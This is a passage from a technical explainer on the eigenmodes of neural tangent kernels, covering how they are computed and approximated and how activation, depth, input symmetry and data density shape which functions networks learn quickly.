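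With more inputs, the kernel itself becomes too large. Mohamadi and colleagues put the stacked kernel for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 at over 1.8 terabytes in double precision. The kernel for ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 classes, would exceed an exabyte (a million terabytes), according to *Determinant Estimation under Memory Constraints and Neural Scaling Laws* (2025).

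Time also limits what researchers can compute. In *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021) computed single-output kernels on all 60,000 CIFAR-10 training and test images. On four V100 GPUs, this took 3 minutes for a small fully connected network, 20 minutes for LeNet and up to 32 hours for ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network.

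Some of this computation is avoidable. *Fast Finite Width Neural Tangent Kernel* (Novak, Sohl-Dickstein and Schoenholz, 2022) compares the direct method with two alternatives. With $n$ inputs, $C$ outputs and $P$ weights, the direct method needs about $n^2C^2P$ multiplications after it has computed the gradients. One alternative obtains the kernel from products with vectors, without multiplying two full gradients together, and suits networks with many outputs and few inputs. The other uses the layer formula above. For a layer with 1,000 units on each side, the formula's two short inner products take 2,000 multiplications per pair of inputs, while multiplying the full gradients takes a million.

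The method based on layer structure was nearly always the faster of the two alternatives on fully connected networks. It was often the only one that could compute the full 1,000 × 1,000 kernel between two ImageNet images. All three methods are in the Neural Tangents library, which can estimate how many operations each would need and select the one that needs the fewest.

### Lanczos iteration

Finding the top modes doesn't require the matrix at all, only a way to multiply it by a vector:

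$$Kv=J(J^\top v).$$

The product $J^\top v$ is a sum of the gradients weighted by the entries of $v$, and one backward pass computes it. This sum is the weight change that gradient descent would make in response to errors in the pattern $v$. Multiplying it by $J$ gives the resulting change in the outputs and takes one pass of forward-mode differentiation. Each pass takes about as much compute as running the network on the data, and neither requires storing $J$ or $K$.

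Repeated multiplication by $K$ turns almost any starting vector towards the top eigenvector, because the part along that eigenvector grows fastest. Lanczos iteration uses the same products more efficiently. At each step it multiplies the latest vector by $K$, subtracts the parts along the earlier vectors and rescales the rest to length 1. After $s$ steps it has $s$ perpendicular vectors and an $s\times s$ matrix that describes how $K$ acts on them. The eigenvectors of this small matrix, converted back to vectors with $n$ entries, approximate the top eigenvectors of $K$.

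On the four-point circle, three steps from the starting vector (1, 0, 0, 0) give the exact eigenvalues 2.64, 2 and 1.36, but miss the sine mode, which is perpendicular to that vector. Sine and cosine share the eigenvalue 2, and in exact arithmetic a single run finds only one eigenvector for each distinct eigenvalue, so a different starting vector would not fix this. Starting with a block of several vectors solves the problem.

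Lin used $2k$ steps to approximate the top $k$ modes, so 25 modes took 50 products. The model was Gemma-3-270M, a language model with 262,144 possible output tokens but only 640 units in its last hidden layer. A vector for the stacked kernel would need one entry per input and token. For weights below the final output matrix $U$, however, the gradients of the outputs are $U$ times the gradients of the 640 hidden units. Lin therefore ran the iteration on

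$$S^{1/2}K_r\,S^{1/2},\qquad S=U^\top U \text{ applied to each input},$$

where $K_r$ is the stacked kernel of the hidden units. This matrix has the same positive eigenvalues as the stacked kernel of the outputs, and its vectors are about 410 times shorter.

The same approach works on larger models. In *The Global Empirical NTK*, Hazelden, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) released gentk, a library that estimates top modes and effective ranks from such products. They applied it to models with up to about 2.5 billion weights, using a kernel that covers hidden activations as well as outputs.

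Lanczos iteration is much less suited to finding the small eigenvalues. In *Spectral Estimation with Free Decompression*, Ameli, van der Heide and colleagues (2025) point out that it needs many more matrix-vector products when the eigenvalues span a wide range. Their alternative computes the eigenvalues of a small random block of the kernel and extrapolates their distribution to the full matrix. This can show how many slow modes there are, but not which patterns they contain, because the method doesn't compute eigenvectors.

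### Cheaper kernels

Mohamadi and colleagues studied the version of the summed kernel that adds the outputs before taking gradients:

$$\hat K(x,x')=\nabla_\theta s(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta s(x'),\qquad s(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt C}\sum_{i=1}^C f_i(x).$$

At initialisation the last layer's weights are independent random numbers. A sum of $C$ such weight vectors, divided by $\sqrt C$, has the same distribution as any one of them, so $s$, the sum of the network's $C$ outputs divided by $\sqrt C$, behaves like a single output. For CIFAR-10, using $s$ in place of the ten outputs reduces the kernel from 1.8 TB to 18 GB. For fully connected ReLU networks at initialisation, the relative error of this approximation provably shrinks as one over the square root of the width, both for the kernel values and for the largest eigenvalue.

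They have no such proof for the smallest eigenvalue. In an eight-layer convolutional network, the full kernel's smallest eigenvalue was close to zero, while the approximate kernel's was above 0.001. Using the approximation would therefore make the slowest mode look far faster than it is. The approximation also got worse in several respects once training began, so it is safer for a forecast from initialisation than for a trained network.

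Novak and colleagues consider the one-output kernel a compromise that harms predictions of how well an architecture will train. In tests by Mohamadi and colleagues, kernel regression was nearly always more accurate with the one-output kernel than with the full one. The added accuracy is good for a classifier, but it also means that the two kernels make different predictions, and the full kernel is the one that describes the network. *On the Low Rank Theory of Data Shapley* (2026) still describes the shortcut in its practical advice on using empirical kernels.

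Random compression also saves memory. Shukla randomly assigned the weights to 128 buckets, multiplied each gradient entry by a random sign, and added up the entries in each bucket. Inner products of the compressed gradients are correct on average, with an error on the order of 10% for 128 buckets. They are accurate enough to estimate the effective rank, but the error would hide small eigenvalues.

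Neural Tangents can also compute the infinite-width kernel. The user describes the layers, and the library applies a recursion like the one by Jacot and colleagues to each pair of inputs. But closed forms exist for only some architectures, and Mohamadi and colleagues note that evaluating them usually takes much more compute than an empirical kernel does, unless the network is extremely wide.

### Alignment and label energy

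Once the modes are known, two measures summarise how well a target $y$ fits them. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues define the alignment as the average of $y(x)\,K(x,x')\,y(x')$ over pairs of inputs. On a dataset this is

$$\alpha(y)=\frac{y^\top Ky}{n^2}=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_k\lambda_k\,(v_k\cdot y)^2=\Big\|\frac1n\sum_i y_i\nabla_\theta f(x_i)\Big\|^2.$$

The last form can be computed without the kernel or its eigenvectors, because it is the squared length of a single averaged gradient. If the initial outputs are zero, $\alpha$ is also proportional to the initial rate at which the squared loss falls. On the four-point circle, $\alpha$ is 0.66 for constant labels and 0.34 for alternating ones.

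A target with high alignment can still be hard to fit completely. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues use alignment as a stand-in for the kernel norm, which measures the squared weight change needed to fit the target exactly. The norm is the sum of the target's squared projections, each divided by its eigenvalue, so it depends on small eigenvalues that are hard to estimate. The paper proves that low alignment forces the norm to be large, but the norm can also be large when alignment is high. For example, suppose 99% of a target's squared length lies along a mode with eigenvalue 1 and 1% along a mode with eigenvalue 0.0001. The alignment is nearly the maximum, yet the last 1% makes the norm about 100 times as large.

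The constant mode can also dominate the score. Suppose 100 of 1,000 inputs have the label 1, the rest have 0, and the kernel is the one above, with values 1 and 0.5. The constant mode then accounts for 10% of the squared length of the labels but 99% of the alignment, so the score measures little more than how common the class is. Subtracting the mean from the labels prevents this.

The label energy on the top $K$ modes ignores the size of the eigenvalues and counts only how much of the target those modes contain:

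$$E_K=\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(v_k\cdot y)^2}{\|y\|^2}.$$

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used the square root of this quantity. They computed it on 12,000 CIFAR-10 images, with the ten classes divided into two groups of five. For the top 50 modes at initialisation, the values were 26.0% for a fully connected network, 25.8% for LeNet and 22.7% for ResNet18. Squaring these gives energies of 6.8%, 6.7% and 5.2%. Random labels would average 0.4%, so the top modes contain much more of the real labels than chance, but over 90% of the energy is outside them. ResNet18 had the lowest energy but the highest test accuracy after training, so the measure is better suited to comparing tasks for one network than to comparing networks on one task.

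### Extending a mode to new inputs

The Nyström extension of $v_k$ to a new input $x$, which appeared earlier in the prediction formula, has two equivalent forms:

$$\psi_k(x)=\frac{1}{\lambda_k}\sum_{i=1}^n K(x,x_i)\,v_k(i)=\frac{1}{\lambda_k}\,\nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\big(J^\top v_k\big).$$

At the original inputs, $\psi_k$ equals $v_k$. Lin leaves out the division by $\lambda_k$, which changes the scale but not the pattern.

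The second form takes less computation when there are many new inputs, because once $J^\top v_k$ is stored, each new input needs only one forward-mode pass. This vector is a direction in weight space, and moving the weights slightly along it changes the outputs in the pattern of mode $k$. For the straight-line model on −1, 0 and 1, the slope mode is $(-1,0,1)/\sqrt2$ with eigenvalue 2. Its weight direction is $(0,\sqrt2)$, so $\psi(x)=x/\sqrt2$ at every $x$. The extension becomes unreliable for modes with small eigenvalues, because dividing by $\lambda_k$ magnifies any error in the kernel values.

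### What can mislead

A sample of $n$ inputs gives at most $n$ modes for each output, and those with the smallest eigenvalues depend heavily on which inputs were drawn. For a two-layer ReLU network on the circle, Kalvankar found that the error on the low-frequency modes shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, so halving it takes four times as many inputs. One can check the modes by splitting the inputs into two halves, extending the modes of one half to the other, and comparing them with the modes computed directly on that half. Modes that differ between the halves need a larger sample.

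Rounding error also limits which eigenvalues can be computed accurately. Forming $K = JJ^\top$ squares the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value of $J$, a problem that Ameli and colleagues stress for kernels in general. If the singular values span a factor of 10,000, the eigenvalues of $K$ span a factor of 100 million. Single precision keeps about seven digits, so eigenvalues below roughly a ten-millionth of the largest are rounding noise. Double precision helps, as does decomposing $J$ directly when it fits in memory.

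Modes with nearly equal eigenvalues can mix even when the kernel is accurate. If two modes have eigenvalues 1.00 and 0.99, an error of 0.01 in the kernel term that links them turns the computed eigenvectors by 32 degrees. If the second eigenvalue were 0.50, the same error would turn them by about 1 degree. Mixing hardly affects the forecast, because the network learns both modes at nearly the same speed, but it can make a plotted eigenvector look like a new pattern. Comparing whole groups of modes is better. For two groups, each containing $k$ perpendicular vectors of length 1, the sum of all squared inner products between the groups is $k$ if they span the same space and about $k^2/n$ if they are unrelated.

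The initial weights also add variation. Kalvankar found that, for a kernel held fixed during training, this variation shrinks as one over the square root of the width. Shukla's estimates of the effective rank for a 20-layer network had a standard deviation of 0.078 over 13 runs at width 16, and 0.077 over 9 runs at width 32. Doubling the width didn't visibly reduce the spread, although some of it came from random sampling in the estimator.

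You can forecast a single network's bias from the kernel at its own initial weights. To describe an architecture, you can average the kernel matrices over seeds, using the same inputs, and decompose the average. Averaging the eigenvectors doesn't work, because their signs are arbitrary and modes with nearly equal eigenvalues can swap order from one seed to the next.

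## Which functions does a fully connected network prefer on evenly spread inputs?

When inputs are spread evenly around a circle, over a sphere or on the corners of a cube, symmetry alone determines the eigenfunctions of a fully connected network's infinite-width kernel. The architecture affects only the eigenvalues, which have an exact formula for a two-layer ReLU network on the circle.

### Waves on a circle

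The initial weights come from a normal distribution with no preferred direction, so rotating every input by the same angle leaves the infinite-width kernel unchanged. On the unit circle, the kernel therefore depends only on the angle between two inputs. Write the inputs as angles $\theta$ and $\varphi$, and average the kernel times a wave over the circle. Substituting $s=\theta-\varphi$ gives

$$\frac1{2\pi}\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}K(\theta-\varphi)\cos k\varphi\,d\varphi=\cos k\theta\cdot\underbrace{\frac1{2\pi}\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}K(s)\cos ks\,ds}_{\lambda_k}.$$

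The expansion of $\cos(k\theta-ks)$ also has a sine term, but it integrates to zero because $K(s)=K(-s)$. The kernel therefore only rescales $\cos k\theta$, so $\cos k\theta$ is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue $\lambda_k$. The same calculation works for $\sin k\theta$, so each frequency $k \geq 1$ has two modes with the same eigenvalue. The argument doesn't depend on the depth or the activation function.

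For the two-layer ReLU network without biases, whose kernel on the circle is $[\sin\theta+2(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta]/\pi$, the integral gives $\lambda_0=6/\pi^2$, $\lambda_1=\tfrac12$ and

$$\lambda_k=\frac{2(k^2+3)}{\pi^2(k^2-1)^2}\ \text{ for even } k,\qquad \lambda_k=0\ \text{ for odd } k\ge3.$$

The table splits each eigenvalue between the two layers and also shows the effect of adding biases that start at zero.

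| Frequency | Input weights | Output weights | Both | Both, plus biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (constant) | 0.203 | 0.405 | 0.608 | 1.108 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.703 |
| 2 | 0.113 | 0.045 | 0.158 | 0.158 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0225 |
| 4 | 0.0153 | 0.0018 | 0.0171 | 0.0171 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0081 |
| 6 | 0.0061 | 0.0003 | 0.0065 | 0.0065 |

Without biases, a network takes about 29 times as long to learn a wave of frequency 4 as one of frequency 1, and about 77 times as long to learn one of frequency 6. The eigenvalues of the constant function and the two waves of frequency 1 make up 80% of the sum of all the eigenvalues.

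The eigenvalues in the four-point example were much closer together: 0.66, 0.5 and 0.34 after division by the number of points. A slow wave and a faster one can have the same values at all four points, so each matrix eigenvalue combines the eigenvalues of several frequencies. For example, the alternating pattern's 0.34 is twice the sum of $\lambda_2$, $\lambda_6$, $\lambda_{10}$ and so on.

### Why the eigenvalues fall as 1/k²

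Integrating by parts twice shows what controls the eigenvalues at high frequencies:

$$\lambda_k\approx\frac{1}{\pi k^2}\left[(-1)^kK'(\pi)-K'(0)\right].$$

$K'(0)$ and $K'(\pi)$ are the kernel's slopes at the two ends of the range from 0 to $\pi$. A smooth kernel would have slope zero at both ends, because it is symmetric about each. The ReLU kernel has slopes of $-1/\pi$ and $1/\pi$, so its graph has a kink at each end. The effects of the two kinks cancel for odd frequencies and add for even ones, giving $\lambda_k\approx2/(\pi^2k^2)$, or about $0.2/k^2$, for even $k$.

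Both kinks come from the input weights. Turning an input by a small angle $\theta$ switches a fraction $\theta/\pi$ of the hidden units on or off, and the input weights of a unit that is off have zero gradient. The input weights' part of the kernel therefore drops in proportion to the angle. The gradients of the output weights are the units' activations, which change continuously, so the output weights' part of the kernel has no kink. The eigenvalues of this part at even frequencies are $4/(\pi^2(k^2-1)^2)$, which fall as $1/k^4$. If only the output weights train, frequency 4 takes 139 times as long to learn as frequency 1.

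### The missing odd frequencies

A zero eigenvalue usually means that a linearised network can't learn a pattern. Here the limitation also applies to the original network, as a rewriting of the ReLU function shows:

$$\max(0,z)=\tfrac12z+\tfrac12|z|.$$

A ReLU hidden unit with $z=w\cdot x$ outputs $\max(z,0)=z/2+|z|/2$. On the circle, the first term is a wave of frequency 1. The second has the same value at opposite points, so it contains only even frequencies. No sum of such units contains frequency 3, 5 or 7, whatever the weights, so feature learning doesn't help the network fit those frequencies. Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019) proved this for circles and for spheres in higher dimensions in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*.

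On a finite dataset, the effect depends on where the points are. With 50 evenly spaced points, each point has another directly opposite it, so the network can't fit $\cos3\theta$ even on the training data. With 51 points, no two are opposite, and $\cos3\theta$ equals $\cos48\theta$ at every point. The network can then fit the data using high even frequencies, but its outputs between the points will be badly wrong. This fit takes about 2,600 times as long as learning frequency 1, according to the kernel's eigenvalues. For an odd number of points, the factor is roughly the square of that number.

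Basri and colleagues observed both problems. They fitted 51 samples of $\cos3\theta$ by optimising the output weights of a bias-free network with 2,000 hidden units, which matched the samples perfectly but fitted poorly between them. When they instead trained the input weights of a 4,000-unit network by gradient descent on 1,001 points, the error at the missing frequencies had not changed significantly after 1,800 iterations.

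Biases solve the problem because they move a unit's kink away from the centre of the circle. They add the term $(\pi-\theta)/\pi$ to the kernel, which adds $\tfrac12$ to the constant's eigenvalue, $2/(\pi^2k^2)$ to the eigenvalue of each odd frequency $k$, and nothing to those of the other even frequencies. The eigenvalues of the odd frequencies now fall at the same rate as those of the even ones, and frequency 3 takes 31 times as long to learn as frequency 1.

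When Basri and colleagues trained a two-layer network with biases, the time needed to reduce the error to 5% grew as $k^{1.94}$, close to the predicted $k^2$. The exponent was also 1.94 for a network with five hidden layers, and 2.11 for a ten-layer network with shortcut connections.

### Spheres and high dimensions

On a sphere, the counterparts of the waves are the spherical harmonics. These are polynomials in the coordinates, and their degree $k$ plays the role of frequency. The harmonic of degree 0 is the constant, those of degree 1 are the coordinates themselves, and those of degree 2 include $x_1x_2$ and $x_1^2-x_2^2$. The Funk–Hecke formula, which *Phase Transition from Random Features to Fully Trainable Networks* (2026) states for uniform inputs, makes them eigenfunctions of any kernel that depends only on the angle between inputs:

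$$\int K(x\cdot y)\,Y(y)\,d\mu(y)=\lambda_k\,Y(x)\quad\text{for every harmonic } Y \text{ of degree } k,$$

where $\mu$ is the uniform distribution. All harmonics of the same degree share one eigenvalue, so the sorted spectrum looks like a staircase. In ten dimensions, the steps for degrees 1, 2 and 4 have 10, 54 and 660 modes. *Diverse Neural Network Learns True Target Functions* (2016) plotted such a staircase for the kernel of the input weights, and found that a kernel matrix on 3,000 points in 15 dimensions followed it closely.

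For inputs with $d$ coordinates, Bietti and Mairal proved that the eigenvalues of the two-layer ReLU kernel fall as $k^{-d}$, where $k$ is the degree, except that they are zero for odd degrees from 3 up. If only the output weights train, the nonzero eigenvalues fall as $k^{-d-2}$. On an ordinary sphere, where $d$ is 3, Basri and colleagues measured learning times that grew as powers of $k$, with exponents between 2.74 and 3.13.

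These rates apply to degrees that are high compared with the input dimension $d$. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and no realistic dataset is large enough to show how a network treats polynomials of degree 1,000 in that many variables. The low degrees matter more, and Yang and Salman derived a simple rule for them in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks* (2019). If the kernel is written as a function of the cosine $u$ of the angle between two inputs, then for large $d$ the eigenvalue of degree $k$ is approximately the $k$th derivative of this function at $u=0$, divided by $d^k$.

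The two-layer ReLU kernel is

$$K(u)=0.318+u+0.477u^2+0.066u^4+\dots$$

For inputs with 784 coordinates, the rule gives eigenvalues of about 0.0013 for degree 1, $1.6\times10^{-6}$ for degree 2 and $4\times10^{-12}$ for degree 4. Learning a quadratic pattern such as $x_1x_2$ therefore takes about 820 times as long as learning a linear one, and learning a pattern of degree 4 takes about 300 million times as long. On the circle, these factors are only 3 and 29. If the inputs filled all 784 dimensions evenly, this network would learn little beyond linear functions in any practical training time.

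The number of modes grows almost as fast as the eigenvalues shrink. There are 307,719 quadratic modes in 784 dimensions, so together they still make up a large part of the spectrum. Yang and Salman point out that images of 576 pixels have about $5\times10^{11}$ harmonics up to degree 5. ImageNet has about 15 million images, far too few to detect smaller eigenvalues.

The spectrum is nearly the same if high-dimensional inputs come from a normal distribution, because their lengths are then almost equal. The eigenfunctions change slightly. Takeuchi, Takeishi and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Tangent Kernels and Fisher Information Matrices for Simple ReLU Networks*, worked them out for a bias-free two-layer network in which only the output weights train. The top eigenfunction is the length of the input, $|x|$, because doubling the input to such a network doubles its output. The coordinates come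 next, followed by quadratic functions such as $x_1x_2/|x|$. In high dimensions, the eigenvalues of these three groups make up about 97% of the total.

### Parities on the Boolean cube

The Boolean cube consists of all lists of $d$ coordinates that are each 1 or −1. A parity function multiplies some of the coordinates, and its degree is the number it uses. For example, $x_1x_2$ has degree 2 and equals 1 when the first two coordinates agree and −1 otherwise. Yang and Salman proved that the parity functions are the eigenfunctions of a fully connected network's tangent kernel at any depth, again with one eigenvalue per degree.

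The proof takes one substitution. On the cube, the kernel depends only on $\sum_i x_iy_i$. Let $z_i=x_iy_i$. Since $x_i^2=1$, the parity of $y$ over a set $S$ of coordinates is the parity of $x$ times the parity of $z$. If $y$ is uniform, so is $z$, and therefore

$$\mathbb E_y\Big[K\Big(\tfrac1d\textstyle\sum_i x_iy_i\Big)\prod_{i\in S}y_i\Big]=\prod_{i\in S}x_i\cdot\mathbb E_z\Big[K\Big(\tfrac1d\textstyle\sum_i z_i\Big)\prod_{i\in S}z_i\Big].$$

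The last factor is the eigenvalue, which by symmetry depends only on the size of $S$. After rescaling, the four points on the circle are the corners of the cube with $d=2$, and the alternating pattern is $x_1x_2$. This is why that network was slower to learn whether the two inputs agree than to learn either input alone.

The same odd degrees are missing here. The majority vote of three inputs is $\tfrac12(x_1+x_2+x_3)-\tfrac12x_1x_2x_3$, and a two-layer ReLU network without biases can learn only the linear part. Its outputs approach ±1.5 when all three inputs agree and ±0.5 otherwise, so they always have the correct sign but never match the targets of ±1.

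### Training all the layers or only the last

To compare architectures, Yang and Salman calculate each degree's share of the sum of the kernel's eigenvalues. In high dimensions, this share is close to that degree's coefficient in the power series in $u$, divided by the sum of all the coefficients. The shares for the two-layer ReLU network without biases are as follows.

| Degree | All layers train | Only the output weights train |
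|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 32% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 24% | 16% |
| 4 | 3.3% | 1.3% |
| 6 and above | 6.9% | 0.9% |

Training the input weights shifts the kernel's emphasis from the constant function to higher-degree polynomials. Yang and Salman found the same tendency across many depths, activation functions and initialisation scales. They then trained finite networks on polynomials of different degrees. Training just the last layer worked meaningfully better than training all layers only when the target was a constant.

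The share is only a rough guide to performance. In the experiments, a larger share for the target's degree generally went with a lower validation loss, but the relationship varied with the degree and which layers were trained. In networks with the S-shaped erf activation, training all the layers always worked at least as well as training only the last, even for targets whose share was larger in the last layer's kernel.

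### Depth

Bietti and Bach (2020), in *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes*, proved that the eigenvalues fall as $k^{-d}$ at any fixed depth, so adding ReLU layers does not change the rate. The rate depends on how sharp the kernel's kinks are, and extra ReLU layers change the size of the kinks but not their sharpness.

On the circle, adding a third layer makes the kink at angle 0 three times as steep and halves the one at 180 degrees, so they no longer cancel. At high frequencies, the eigenvalues become about $0.35/k^2$ for even $k$ and $0.25/k^2$ for odd $k$. Depth therefore restores the missing odd frequencies even without biases. *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning* (2026) finds that in deeper networks the eigenvalues on the circle grow as the square of the depth and still decay as $1/k^2$.

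*On the Similarity between the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels* (2020) showed that, on the sphere, the eigenvalues of the tangent kernel fall at the same rate as those of the Laplace kernel, $e^{-c\|x-y\|}$, which has no layers. Bietti and Bach classified MNIST digits using the tangent kernels of networks with two to five layers, and accuracy stayed between 98.46% and 98.53%. They concluded that the fixed-kernel theory can't explain why depth helps fully connected networks.

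Yang and Salman nevertheless found that depth matters. On a cube with 128 coordinates, the number of hidden layers that gives degree $k$ its largest share increases with $k$, much more strongly for erf than for ReLU. In their training experiments, deeper ReLU networks learned higher-degree polynomials better, up to a best depth beyond which more layers reduced the share and hurt performance. They also found a best depth on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

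The two results are compatible because they describe different parts of the spectrum. Bietti and Bach's theorem covers very high frequencies, where only the rate of decay matters. Yang and Salman looked at the lowest few degrees, which account for most of the spectrum in high dimensions, and depth changes the balance between those. Extra depth also strengthens the constant mode, which is a disadvantage. Murray, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Spectrum of the NTK via a Power Series Expansion*, found that the largest eigenvalue stood out more in five-layer networks than in two-layer ones, especially with ReLU.

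### Smooth activation functions

A smooth activation such as tanh produces a kernel without kinks, so its eigenvalues fall faster than any power of $k$, as Bietti and Bach showed. Murray and colleagues gave explicit rates for two-layer networks, and their upper bound for tanh contains the factor $e^{-(\pi/2)\sqrt k}$. Between frequencies 4 and 100, this factor alone shrinks about 290,000-fold, while $1/k^2$ shrinks only 625-fold. With a bell-shaped Gaussian activation, the decay is exponential in $k$ rather than $\sqrt k$. For activations between ReLU and fully smooth functions, *Uniform Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) shows that the eigenvalues fall faster the more times the activation can be differentiated.

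A step function, which jumps from 0 to 1, is rougher than ReLU. Its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so only the last layer can learn. Bietti and Bach found that with step functions, unlike with ReLU, each added layer makes the eigenvalues fall more slowly.

At low degrees, the differences between activations can reverse. Murray and colleagues computed the power-series coefficients for two-layer networks scaled so that signals keep the same variance from layer to layer. The constant and linear terms account for 77% of the total for ReLU, 91% for tanh and 99.7% for the sigmoid. But the constant term alone has a slightly smaller share for tanh (41%) than for ReLU (44%). Its share for the sigmoid is 92%, so even two smooth activations can give very different weights to the simplest functions.

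A recent application in physics relies on the preference for smoothness. In *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I*, Ghosh, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used neural networks to reconstruct correlation functions, which describe how measurements at different points in a physical system are related. Their training loss contained a symmetry equation and the function's value at one point, and they built the function's behaviour near one end of the interval into the network. Infinitely many functions meet these conditions, but networks with smooth activations (tanh or GELU) came within a few percent of the known physical answers. ReLU networks gave rougher functions and worse results. The networks had only 64 or 128 units per layer and were trained with Adam, so the kernel theory explains this result only qualitatively.

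### Where "biased toward simple functions" fails

Researchers often summarise these results as "neural networks prefer simple functions". Yang and Salman proved a weak version of this claim, with "simple" meaning low degree, for all fully connected networks on the cube. The eigenvalues never increase from one even degree to the next, or from one odd degree to the next. The theorem doesn't compare even degrees with odd ones, and it allows all the eigenvalues within each group to be equal.

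A two-layer ReLU network without biases can learn degree 4 but not degree 3. In an erf network without biases, flipping the sign of every input flips the sign of the output, because erf is an odd function. The network can therefore learn the parity of three inputs, but it can't learn any nonzero even function, including a constant.

Yang and Salman also repeated an earlier experiment that had suggested a general bias towards simplicity. They drew 10,000 random networks with two hidden layers of 40 units and recorded the sign of each network's output at each of the 128 corners of the seven-dimensional cube. With ReLU, one function came up more than 10% of the time, but with erf and a weight variance of 4, no function came up twice.

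The last layer's kernel explains the difference, because it is also the covariance of a random network's outputs. For the ReLU networks, the constant function accounted for over 80% of the sum of this kernel's eigenvalues. For an erf network with 32 layers and a weight variance of 4, all the odd degrees had the same eigenvalue and the even degrees had eigenvalues of zero. If only that network's last layer were trained, the network would learn the parity of all seven inputs as fast as it would learn to copy one of them.

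## How do real data and other architectures change the eigenfunctions?

The waves, spherical harmonics and parity functions depend on two symmetries. A fully connected network's kernel treats every direction of the input space alike, and the inputs are spread evenly over those directions. The eigenfunctions change for real datasets, which are not spread evenly, and for convolutional networks, whose kernels do not treat all directions alike.

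### Learning is slower where data are sparse

An uneven density stretches and squeezes the waves on a circle. Basri, Galun and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density*, derived the modes of a two-layer ReLU network with biases in which only the hidden layer trains. For inputs at angles $x$ and $z$, the modes satisfy

$$\lambda f(x)=\int K(x-z)\,p(z)\,f(z)\,dz,\qquad K(s)=\frac{(1+\cos s)(\pi-|s|)}{4\pi}.$$

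Differentiating twice gives their shape. The kernel's slope jumps by $-1/\pi$ at $s=0$, and at high frequencies this kink outweighs everything else, which leaves

$$f''(x)\approx-\frac{p(x)}{\pi\lambda}\,f(x).$$

Where the density $p$ is constant, the solution is a wave of frequency $k=\sqrt{p/\pi\lambda}$. Each mode has a single eigenvalue $\lambda$, so its frequency varies with the square root of the density. In one example, three arcs of the circle had densities in the ratio 1:2:4, and each mode oscillated about twice as fast in the densest arc as in the sparsest. The same pattern appeared in the numerically computed modes of a ten-layer network. The eigenvalues change much less than the shapes of the modes. In the three-arc example, by the formula, they are about 7% below those for evenly spread inputs.

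Rearranging the expression for the frequency gives $\lambda\approx p/(\pi k^2)$. The network therefore takes time proportional to $k^2/p$ to learn a wave of frequency $k$ in a region of density $p$, so halving the density doubles the time. If the wave covers the whole circle, the network learns it last in the sparsest region, which determines the total time. On spheres in $d$ dimensions, experiments by Basri and colleagues suggest a time proportional to $k^d/p$.

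This makes early stopping less effective at removing noise, because no single stopping time suits both sparse and dense regions. If one region has 16 times the data density of another, then by the time the network has learned a signal of frequency 2 in the sparse region, it has also learned any signal or noise at frequency 8 in the dense one.

The proofs in that work cover piecewise-constant densities. *Tuning Frequency Bias in Neural Network Training with Nonuniform Data* (2022) proved that networks learn low frequencies first on more general uneven data, by weighting the data points so that sums over them approximate integrals.

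### Why the leading modes are constant and linear

High-dimensional inputs are usually almost perpendicular once their mean is subtracted. For 784 independent coordinates, the cosine $u$ of the angle between two inputs is typically about 0.036, and its square is about 0.0013. In the two-layer ReLU kernel, $K(u)=0.318+u+0.477u^2+\dots$, the terms after the second are therefore tiny for most pairs of different inputs. They matter only when an input is paired with itself, where $u=1$ and they add up to 0.68.

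With the inputs scaled to length 1 and stacked as the rows of a matrix $X$, the kernel matrix is approximately

$$K\approx0.318\,\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top+XX^\top+0.68\,I,$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones and $I$ is the identity matrix. The first term produces the constant mode. The second produces modes that are linear functions of the input. The third has no preferred pattern, and adds the same amount to every eigenvalue.

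For 10,000 such inputs, the eigenvalue is about 3,200 for the constant mode, about 13 on average for the 784 linear modes, and close to 0.7 for the remaining 9,200 or so. The network therefore learns a typical linear pattern about 20 times as fast as a nonlinear one. Other activation functions and depths change the three coefficients, and some remove the constant, but the same argument applies. The argument fails for a network whose only inputs are the two coordinates of a pixel, because two-dimensional inputs are rarely close to perpendicular.

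### Early training can mimic a linear model

If the kernel is close to that of a linear model, the network should behave like a linear model early in training. Hu, Xiao and colleagues proved this for two-layer networks, under certain conditions, in *The Surprising Simplicity of the Early-Time Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2020).

- The inputs have mean zero and a large number $d$ of coordinates. They are linear mixtures of independent variables without heavy tails, and no direction has far more variance than the average direction.
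- The number of examples is at least of order $d^{1+\alpha}$, for some fixed $\alpha$ between 0 and ¼, and at most a power of $d$.
- The width is also at least of order $d^{1+\alpha}$ if only the first layer trains. If only the second layer trains, ReLU and other activations with a nonzero average need a width of order $d^{2+\alpha}$.
- Training has run for at most about $(d\log d)/\eta$ steps, where $\eta$ is the learning rate.

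Under these conditions, the mean squared gap between the network's outputs and the linear model's shrinks as a power of $d$, on both training data and new data. The labels can be any bounded values. If every direction of the input has reasonable variance, the time limit lets the linear model come close to its best fit. The network can leave the lazy regime after that time, so the theorem needs far less width than proofs that cover all of training.

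The proof bounds the difference between the network's initial kernel matrix and the linear model's. Over all $n^2$ entries, the small differences add up to a total as large as the linear part. But this total is spread over many eigenvectors, so the largest eigenvalue of the difference is at most of order $n/d^{1+\alpha}$, compared with $n/d$ for the linear part.

When the second layer trains, the simple model also needs a term that depends on the length of the input. Hu and colleagues trained a ReLU network on a target that included the input's length, and the simple model tracked the network much better with this term than without it. The term has little effect if all the inputs have nearly the same length.

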